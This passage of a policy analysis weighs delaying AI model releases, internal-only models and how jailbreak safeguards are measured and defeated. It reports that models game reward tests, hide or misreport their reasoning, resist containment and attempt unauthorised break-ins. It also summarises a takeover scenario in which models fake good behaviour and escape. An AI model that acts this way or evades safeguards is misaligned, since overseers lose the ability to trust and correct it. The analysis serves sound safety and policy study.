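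To see how robust this was, Commey varied 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted open weights in 6.8%.

These are shares of the settings Commey chose to try, not probabilities that a policy is right, and they depend heavily on that choice. With narrower ranges for the inputs, controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges, it was best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

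The results also depend heavily on the assumed benefits of openness. Controlled access was best 31.5% of the time in the quarter of combinations where release had the smallest benefits, and 6.5% of the time in the quarter where it had the largest. The objection is about how quickly attackers find substitutes, which had less effect. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases with the slowest attackers and 12.9% with the fastest. The model therefore can't settle the argument, but it suggests that proving attackers have substitutes is not enough to justify release.

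### Casual attackers, short lags and coordinated delay

The amount of opportunistic misuse made the largest difference. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. Even if intelligence agencies will get a capability anyway, a developer can still have good reason to keep it from thousands of people who would use it only if it were easy. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still stop these people, which is why safeguarded open weights usually did better than unrestricted ones in Commey's analysis.

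This reply was stronger in April than in September. Between those dates, casual attackers had few ways to get help with exploits from a model like Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 then offered similar help, and simple techniques could defeat its safeguards. Attackers still need some skill to choose a target and get into its network, so not everyone who downloads the model can use it well. But withholding a model of Mythos Preview's level now hinders fewer casual attackers than it did in April.

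Toner's adaptation buffer also answers the objection, because it needs only a short lag before the capability spreads. She finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want something similar, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. Toner also discusses a more optimistic argument, that defenders with the newest model can always protect themselves against attackers with an older one. On that view, a lead of a few months is enough, provided defenders never lose it. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but wants it to be one part of a wider effort.

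The Firefox experiment shows that a lead in model capability doesn't protect people while they wait for a software update. A better model could help Mozilla find flaws sooner, but GLM-5.3 attacked users who hadn't yet received fixes that already existed. A lead might still help a software maker test and ship updates faster, which would shorten the wait.

Developers can also agree to delay together, which gains time until someone outside the agreement supplies the capability. OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their strongest hacking models in April, so attackers had to wait for a third supplier. According to eWeek, even Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and security hardening. The weak safeguards that Fasano and colleagues found suggest that the two weeks achieved little, but Z.ai evidently accepted that some delay was appropriate.

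A wider agreement would be hard to reach. Commey points out that US export controls on chips may slow the training of future models, but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. China's rules for AI services offered to its own public give it no way to recall weights that people abroad have copied. Both governments also have policies that promote open-weight models. An agreement among American developers could therefore delay attackers by about as long as Chinese open-weight models lag behind theirs, which for hacking is probably four to seven months at present.

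### Marginal risk and the clauses that cite a rival

Any estimate of what a release would do should account for substitutes. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. Commey credits Sayash Kapoor and colleagues with applying this idea to open models. They argued in 2024 that people should judge an open model against its substitutes.

In 2026 Anthropic proposed a scale that applies a similar test to jailbreaks, which are methods for getting around a model's safeguards. The proposal followed the US government's June order, which cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the order as a response to a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

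Riegler and colleagues describe the resulting draft, which rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent harness and no extra expert help. These conditions stop a developer from citing a substitute that only a specialist could use. Developers still benefit from low scores for their own products, so someone else should assign them.

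Some companies have written a version of this reasoning into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Anthropic's policy in 2025 also allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, on the ground that it would then add little to the total risk.

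A clause like this is reasonable if only one company has it, because once a rival has given everyone a capability, strict safeguards on an equivalent model mostly inconvenience legitimate users. But if several companies have such clauses, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little, although together they have removed the protection. If they treat a rival's expected release as enough to invoke the clause, they don't need to wait for the rival to act.

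Small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each new release gives attackers 10% more help than the best model already available. No single release looks serious, but ten in a row multiply the help by about 2.6. A developer that measures only marginal risk over existing models will miss this cumulative increase, so it also needs a fixed limit on the absolute level of help.

The clauses are less dangerous if a company has to show that attackers can already use the rival's model for the same attack. GPT-5.5 would not have met that condition in April, because OpenAI had restricted the capability much as Anthropic had. GLM-5.3 would have met it in September for many of the exploits that Mythos Preview could write. But GLM-5.3 would not have justified relaxing the safeguards on Mythos 5, which was still far ahead, or the safeguards against helping with biological weapons, because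 a rival's skill at hacking is irrelevant to those.

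## Whether delay only moves the risk to a later date

A developer that withholds a model can still use it to build a stronger one, and the public will probably get one or the other in the end. Critics of delay conclude that waiting postpones the danger without reducing it, or even adds to it. Some worry that research will continue in private, widening the gap between the models developers have and those the public can use. Others expect the eventual release to be a larger shock, or expect power to concentrate in the few organisations with access. Some economists add that people learn about a technology's harms mainly by using it, so they learn little by waiting. These worries depend on different facts, so a particular delay may justify only some of them.

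### Private research while the public waits

The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might overtake human control. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on its notes blog, appeared about four months after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. The author is mainly concerned with outcomes far worse than a wave of hacking, in which AI systems seize control of the world, either for goals no human holds or on behalf of a small group. The argument starts from a simplified takeover:

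1. A company starts using a new model internally. The model does AI research on its own and helps to build a stronger successor.
2. The company releases the successor to the public. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise the company puts it to work on research, and the cycle repeats.

The author thinks that intervening at the public release would be too late, even though the catastrophe happens after it. A model that does all of a company's research will shape the goals of the models it builds. If it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, its successors probably will be too. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to that successor. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, years after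 anyone could have stopped it by refusing a public release.

The author doubts that a company could keep such a model private until it is safe, because a model that capable could fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release, or escape. Competition and the model's enormous usefulness would also push the company to release it.

Delaying public release also has drawbacks. Society has less time to understand what AI can do, and outsiders can't use the best models for safety research or to coordinate a response. The post argues that giving access to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, provides only a small part of the benefits of public release. It therefore recommends against delaying public release unless companies also slow development and internal use. If a model can nearly or fully automate AI research, the post recommends releasing it to the public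 before using it for research.

This advice is tentative, and the post includes several points against it. Rivals can use a public model to speed up their own research or train their own models on its outputs. The author calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release. Delaying public release could also be a political step towards delaying internal use, and might then be worth doing even if its direct effect is bad.

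Delaying release worsens the danger in step 1 mainly by keeping outsiders from seeing it and reacting. The delay doesn't create that danger, because the company would probably have used the model for research anyway. A delay does less damage if independent evaluators can examine the internal models and publish what they find.

### Misuse over months and over years

The same post separately assesses how delay affects catastrophic misuse by people, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. In the near term, delaying the first models that pose a non-negligible risk of such misuse probably reduces the danger. In the medium term, the effect is unclear, because public use reveals risks and lets more defenders prepare. In the long term, delay is likely to be harmful. The post argues that the worst weapons may come from technologies that future superintelligent systems invent, so society's general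 success in managing AI will matter more than any particular defence against hacking or disease.

The near-term conclusion supports giving defenders access first for a limited period, as in the scenario Landolt and colleagues modelled. The long-term conclusion depends on a forecast about superintelligence, so someone who rejects the forecast has little reason to accept the conclusion.

The author nevertheless thought that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because the model posed no significant risk of *global* catastrophe. But Anthropic withheld the model largely to prevent far smaller attacks, such as criminals shutting down a hospital or a water company, and the author does not weigh these.

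### The debate over internal-only models

By November 2026, the worry about private research had become a dispute inside the companies. Mills (2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reported in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models.

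Mills mostly describes fears that companies will lose control of their models, rather than that criminal customers will misuse them. Models learn to cheat on the tests that reward them, and the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Keeping such a model inside the company does little about either problem. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. The July attack on Hugging Face, carried out mainly by an unreleased OpenAI model, had already shown that a model can do harm before release.

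Internal use may have weaker protection than public use. Fortune's *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not applied safeguards to their internal models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more reassuring about one company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

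In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton used a METR chart to estimate how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one between late February and late September. Brinton estimated an average gap of about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 5.4 points after accounting for the period when Fable was unavailable.

Faster progress makes any given delay matter more. METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks to study how fast its models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a three-month gap contains as much progress as a gap of nearly six months used to. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of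 the acceleration, which fits the first step of the AI Futures argument. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, because METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Public release takes work that research doesn't require, such as building classifiers, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners and training the model to make slides. Patel argues that this work slows a company down just as being first to superintelligence becomes more rewarding than serving customers. He cites a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness says that Anthropic itself now accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

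Patel's remedy is a rule that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. The company could still delay the release to build safeguards, and the public version could refuse to help with hacking, weapons or frontier AI research. But delaying the release would also hold up the company's own research.

Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use in building its successor, where an untrustworthy system could do more damage than anywhere else. This is persuasive when a company doubts its own control of the model, but less so when the only worry is malicious customers, because a model that obeys criminals may still be fairly safe with the company's own engineers. Patel answers that monitors too weak to catch a model helping with a bioweapon would also miss it sabotaging the next model.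 But a monitor could be good at detecting jailbreaks and poor at detecting sabotage, because in a jailbreak the user disguises a request, while in sabotage the model disguises its own actions.

Ninety days of public release without trouble might also prove little. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found most of the essay convincing but doubted that such a period was strong evidence that a model could safely build its successor. A model that can fake good behaviour in a company's tests might do the same with customers.

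### Whether a later release is a larger jump

The AI Futures post also warns that society may be less prepared for a sudden improvement than for the same improvement in small steps. People who have used a slightly weaker model have some idea of what the next one will do. Banks have seen fraud committed with the weaker model, and software maintainers have handled bug reports produced with it.

Whether a delay causes a jump in capability depends on which model the company releases afterward. Suppose a company's models improve by one unit a month and it normally releases a model every two months, so each release is two units better than the last. If it delays its next release by six months and then publishes its newest model, the public gets an improvement of eight units at once. If it instead publishes the model it had originally planned to release, and stays six months behind from then on,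 each release is still two units better than the last.

According to the post, a steady lag of this kind could even be the best protection against misuse in the near and medium term, because defenders would always have better models than attackers. The post also notes that maintaining the lag would take discipline and cost a great deal of money. A company under financial pressure might close the gap all at once. A thief or a rival could also close it, and the larger the gap had become, the larger the jump would be.

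Developers can reduce the jump by withholding a capability instead of a whole model. When Anthropic released Fable with strong safeguards on hacking and biology, the public could get used to the model's other abilities. The public could still face a jump in the blocked skills if the safeguards fail, but defenders can prepare for it if they know what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute published its tests of Mythos Preview months before most people could use a comparable model. Reading test results prepares defenders less well than using the model, but much better than having no warning.

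The objection is weakest for capabilities that are too dangerous to learn about through exposure. Gradual release can help a bank improve its fraud checks because the bank survives each round of fraud. Society can't safely adapt to increasingly lethal pathogens in the same way.

### Power during the delay

While a company withholds a model, it decides who gets the benefits. The AI Futures post gives the risk of extreme concentration of power as one of the main reasons for broad release, because a small group with much better AI than everyone else could use it to take control. The author thinks that if such a takeover counts as misuse, delaying release probably makes misuse worse.

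This danger grows with the size and length of the gap. A vendor that gets a flaw-finding model five months before its competitors has an unfair advantage, but it shrinks once they get the model too. When a company keeps a model for internal use only, its advantage has no such end. Some of the people Mills describes want frontier intelligence to stay within the top AI companies, which could give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. A few companies would then keep the best general tools permanently and decide which uses to sell.

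Release would not remove all of this power, because the company still controls a hosted model. If the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, as Patel allows, the company also keeps the skill that most helps it extend its lead. The public then mainly gains knowledge of what the company has and a chance to object. If the public version does help with AI research, rivals gain ground on the leader. The AI Futures post counts the wider spread of frontier capabilities as a benefit of release and the leader's smaller lead as a cost. Both come from the same change, and which matters more depends on whether one fears a single dominant company more than a close race.

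Outside inspection could limit the power of a company that keeps its models private, but the company may control what the inspectors can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

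### Learning by waiting

Two economic models lead to different conclusions about delay because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn of a technology's harms. Both concern how widely an economy uses AI, not when a company releases a particular AI model, but the disagreement also applies to release decisions.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology will turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back, and the damage grows with the technology's capability. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch when:

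gain from using the new technology now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck with it after a disaster

Here *μ* is the current belief that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if one is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Waiting lowers *μ*, so sectors should switch gradually, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

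In their example, the estimated probability that the technology will cause a disaster starts at 20%, and if a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60. Faster growth justifies a longer delay here because it makes a disaster worse, and because a short wait loses little when the later benefits will be so large. When the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

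These decades depend heavily on how long a disaster takes to become apparent, so they are not a guide to how long a company should withhold a model. If a disaster became apparent after one year on average instead of 20, the same condition would lead to full adoption after about seven years in the slower-growing case.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume in their model that learning takes the same time however many sectors have adopted the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They accept that early use might teach people more, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. They also accept that faster adoption can be the best choice if regulation prevents misuse.

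### Learning by use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changes the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his two-period model, a planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each period. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability *μ*. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of AI adopted, so the planner is certain to learn the truth under full adoption and learns nothing without any adoption.

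If the planner can reverse adoption, the expected value of adopting everything at once is:

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

The first two terms are the expected gain or loss in the first period. The last term is the value of continuing in the second period if AI proves harmless, with *δ* as the weight on the future. A planner may therefore accept an expected loss in the first period to learn whether AI is harmless.

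Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which tests can reveal harm without any adoption. The table shows the share of AI the planner should adopt in the first period. It applies his formulas to a case where the damage is four times the benefit, *δ* is 0.9, and lab tests would reveal an existing harm half the time.

| How the planner learns | Can adoption be reversed? | If the chance of harm is 20% | If it is 26% |
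|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Either | All | None |
| In the lab | Yes | All | None |
| In the lab | No | None | None |
| By use | Yes | All | All |
| By use | No | 69% | 47% |

At 26%, AI is a slightly bad bet, so a planner who can't learn from use should avoid it. A planner who can learn only from use should adopt some of it, or all of it if adoption is reversible. At 20%, AI is a good bet, but a planner who can't undo adoption should hold some of it back, or all of it if the planner can learn in a lab instead.

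Which assumption fits depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. These harms depend on how millions of people respond. A model's hacking ability is easier to test before release, as the UK institute did on simulated networks, and so is much of its knowledge of virology.

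Observing how a model is used may also be a slow way to learn about attackers. Someone with a valuable exploit hides it, as the US National Security Agency did with EternalBlue. A period with little visible misuse, like the one after GPT-2's release, therefore doesn't show whether attackers are ignoring the model or using it well. Gans assumes that full adoption reveals any harm within one period, which is too optimistic for deliberate misuse.

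### Partial access, permanent harm and better defences

Developers can learn from use without releasing a model to everyone. Project Glasswing showed that reviewing and patching were the bottleneck, which developers would not have learned from the model's test scores or from a period of secrecy. A few dozen security teams looking for problems can learn more than the same number of ordinary customers. Gans's formula leaves out this difference because it treats all users alike. It implies that developers learn little from a small programme, since the chance of discovering harm rises only with the share of adoption.

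A developer still learns less about criminals from trusted partners than it would from a small public release, because trusted partners have no reason to disguise their requests or sell stolen access. But a small public release would also give some criminals access.

Some harms are too severe to learn about through use. In Gans's model, the planner learns of the damage by suffering it for one period, even when adoption is reversible. If the damage were 1,000 times the benefit, trying the technology would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 0.2%. For a pathogen that kills millions of people, the first clear evidence from use could be the deaths themselves. Even Gans, in a commentary on the same subject, calls for making AI adoption more reversible as insurance against real damage. A hosted release fits that advice better than published weights do.

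Delay can also be worthwhile when nobody learns anything from it, provided defences improve in the meantime. Suppose releasing a model today would cause 100 units of harm. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a six-month delay that only postpones this harm is worth about 2 units. If defenders reduce the harm by 3% a month during the delay, it falls to about 83 units. But if the company spends the six months building a successor that would do 20% more harm, and releases it instead, the total is back at 100. To keep the gain, the company would have to release the original model or block the more dangerous skills in the new one.

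## When the safeguards on a model are strong enough

A developer that delays a release until its safeguards work has to decide when they work well enough. If it waited for perfect safeguards, it would never release the model. By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN (2025). The developer therefore has to judge how much effort a bypass takes, and what an attacker could do with it before somebody fixes it.

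### Layers and thresholds

Developers of hosted models combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers on what users ask and what the model answers, and search stored conversations for patterns that aren't visible in any single message. Staff can then restrict or close the user's account. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a two-tier system in which a fast classifier flags anything related to hacking, biology or chemistry, and a slower model reads the flagged messages and decides which answers to block.

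Two layers of safeguards help most if they fail on different requests. If each misses 10% of harmful requests and the failures are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they fail on the same requests, the second layer adds nothing. For this reason, OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful biology requests and trains its classifiers separately.

An attack with many steps also gives the safeguards many chances to catch it. Suppose a network intrusion takes 50 harmful requests and the safeguards miss 20% of them, which is about the miss rate OpenAI reports for hacking requests on a deliberately difficult test. An attacker who retries each request until it gets through would need about 250 attempts. The safeguards would block about 200 of those, which is plenty of evidence for closing the account.

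A universal jailbreak removes this protection. It makes the model help with a wide range of harmful tasks as if it had no safeguards, so the attacker can go through all 50 steps without being blocked. Developers therefore worry much more about universal jailbreaks than about a trick that unlocks one answer.

Classifiers also block harmless requests. A developer can adjust how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it, and a stricter setting catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless requests. If a stricter setting catches 99 but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, it stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. The stricter setting might be worthwhile if the harmful requests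 seek help with a pathogen, but it would not be for spam.

OpenAI's figures for biology show this trade-off, and they also show that better training can reduce it. The figures cover only the refusals trained into each model, not the effect of any classifiers.

| Model | Severe requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 30.4% |
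| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. GPT-5.5 cut those refusals by almost three quarters with hardly any loss of safety. GPT-5.6 Sol refused even fewer harmless requests but was slightly less safe at this layer.

### Measuring a safeguard's strength

Developers want to know how much effort an attacker would need to bypass a model's safeguards, and the closest measure is the number of hours experts take to find a universal jailbreak. But that number depends on the testers as well as the model, since a team with better tools or inside knowledge of the classifiers will finish sooner. If testers find no jailbreak, that shows only that they would need more time than they had.

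*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI ran the same automated toolkit against four leading models. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every field, or $24 for hacking alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000. A skilled attacker could do better than the toolkit, so the figures are more useful for comparing companies than for predicting the cost of a real attack.

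The share of harmful requests blocked, which engineers call recall, is easier to measure. On OpenAI's test for GPT-5.6, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases. A developer can rerun such a test on every new version. But because the test requests stay the same, the test doesn't measure how well the system blocks real attackers, who change their requests after each refusal.

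The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. An average over all users doesn't show which users are blocked most. If 5% of sessions include a block, most people will hardly notice, but a virologist may be blocked every day.

The speed of detection and repair matters because a jailbreak stops being useful once the developer fixes it. Suppose attackers need *F* days on average to find a new universal jailbreak after the developer closes the last one, and the developer needs *R* days to notice and fix it. Attackers then have a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

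share of time exposed = *R* / (*F* + *R*)

If *F* is 30 days, a developer that takes 15 days to repair the safeguards leaves the model exposed a third of the time, compared with about 6% for one that takes two days. Halving the repair time reduces exposure as much as doubling *F*, the time attackers need, and may be easier.

A developer can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* criticises most AI companies for excluding jailbreaks from the programmes through which outsiders report security problems. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5's hacking safeguards. Researchers can submit findings without signing a confidentiality agreement and may publish them later, but the programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biological weapons.

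Some jailbreaks are spread over many innocent-looking requests, so catching one that nobody reports requires stored conversations. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all conversations with the model to be stored for 30 days, even for business customers. It later exempted eligible customers while it built a system that keeps the records on the customer's own cloud servers.

### How long safeguards have held against AISI

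AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to test them, has the longest public record of how many hours experts need to break a model's safeguards. Its leader, Davies, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same roughly 40-fold difference, but only for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies' team needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on the safeguards, because more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

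The rise did not continue in the 2026 tests. In April, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

OpenAI reports that in every round of testing, AISI found universal jailbreaks that got GPT-5.6 to help with hacking, often within hours. The model appeared to keep its full skill when testers used them. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

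The testers had help that a criminal would not have. OpenAI gave them the exact wording of its rules, showed them the monitor's reasoning, and told them immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. Without this help, a criminal would need longer, though nobody knows how much.

FAR.AI failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol and AISI succeeded, but the two results are compatible. FAR.AI's toolkit automatically recombined known techniques, while AISI's experts could invent new ones and adapt them as they learned. The model's safeguards would probably stop an attacker who relies on published techniques, but not a skilled team that keeps trying.

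The hours don't establish a trend, because the tests covered different harms and gave the testers different amounts of help. AISI's methods have also improved. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Safeguards may have become stronger while attacks improved about as quickly.

### From test results to a safety case

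A safety case connects these numbers to the decision whether to release a model, which they cannot settle on their own. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, and in May 2025 published an example for safeguards against misuse. The argument begins with a claim, for instance that offering a model to the public through a hosted service will not appreciably raise the chance of a severe attack. Smaller claims support it, each with its own evidence, so a critic can challenge one of them without rejecting the rest.

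A safety case for misuse needs a threat model, which describes who might use the system to do harm and what currently holds them back. OpenAI takes this approach in its published reasoning about GPT-5.6. For hacking, OpenAI considers a break-in at an industrial control system, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a theft of billions of dollars from international banks. It judges that the groups who might attempt these currently lack the skill, staff or money, so the safeguards have to keep the model from supplying what they lack. For biology, it assumes that an attacker would need repeated help over many steps, and that frequent refusals and bans would disrupt the project even if an occasional answer got through.

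The developer then has to show that the safeguards work against people trying to defeat them. OpenAI used over 700,000 processor-hours to run automated attacks against its own system. With the best universal jailbreak from this search, the model solved 10% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, compared with about 83% when nothing blocked it. After repairs, it solved none. Four private red teams also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and before launch OpenAI fixed everything they found.

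AISI's results undermine one step of this argument. OpenAI is less concerned about jailbreaks that unlock a single task, because serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges and developing a separate jailbreak for each would take too much effort. But some of AISI's jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, such as finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it, so an attacker would need only one jailbreak for the whole task.

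The case for release then depends on outsiders needing much longer than AISI did to get past the safeguards, and on OpenAI catching those who succeed. It also depends on OpenAI's judgement that current models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking well-defended targets on their own. This case may be strong enough for GPT-5.6, but it becomes less convincing as models improve.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for hacking. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Over several weeks, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. The model then refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI decided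 on 1 September that it could release Astra, but at first it let only a small group of testers use the model for the most advanced hacking work, with access for more defenders to follow.

Safeguards against malicious users don't cover harm that a model causes on its own initiative, so OpenAI needed separate evidence about that risk. In a test designed to induce models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests covered different situations, but the differing results are a good reason not to let a developer choose all the tests that support its own safety case.

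### Claude Fable 5: released, suspended and restored

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were strong enough to offer the public a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards.

Anthropic published several kinds of evidence about Fable's safeguards. Outside testers in a bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another partner sent Fable single harmful requests about hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. More than 95% of sessions never triggered the switch to a weaker model. But AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic had not said whether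 testers had found partial jailbreaks.

AISI's progress was probably more informative than the bounty hunters' 1,000 hours, because bounty hunters vary in skill and many people working separately may achieve less than an experienced team in the same total time. Anthropic aimed to make a universal jailbreak so slow and expensive to develop that the company could detect and stop the attacker before anyone used the method widely. It didn't claim that such a jailbreak was impossible.

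The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after the launch and ten days after an executive order on AI security. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could get around the safeguards.

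Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company checked whether these outputs gave an attacker anything new. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

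If those tests are right, the bypass provided no uplift. Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It concluded that the Amazon technique had unblocked only requests within this safety margin.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

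Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier probably did more to settle the dispute than to make the model safer. Blocking one known technique 99% of the time is also weak evidence that the safeguards would block techniques nobody has reported. The government and Anthropic had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, so a demonstration whose results weaker models could reproduce was enough to take Fable away from every user for more than two weeks.

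### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic began drafting a 0-to-4 scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and it wants the scale to become such a standard. Anthropic's published draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What reviewers assess | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | Even experts work much faster |
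| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the technique works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work and remains confidential | It is already public |

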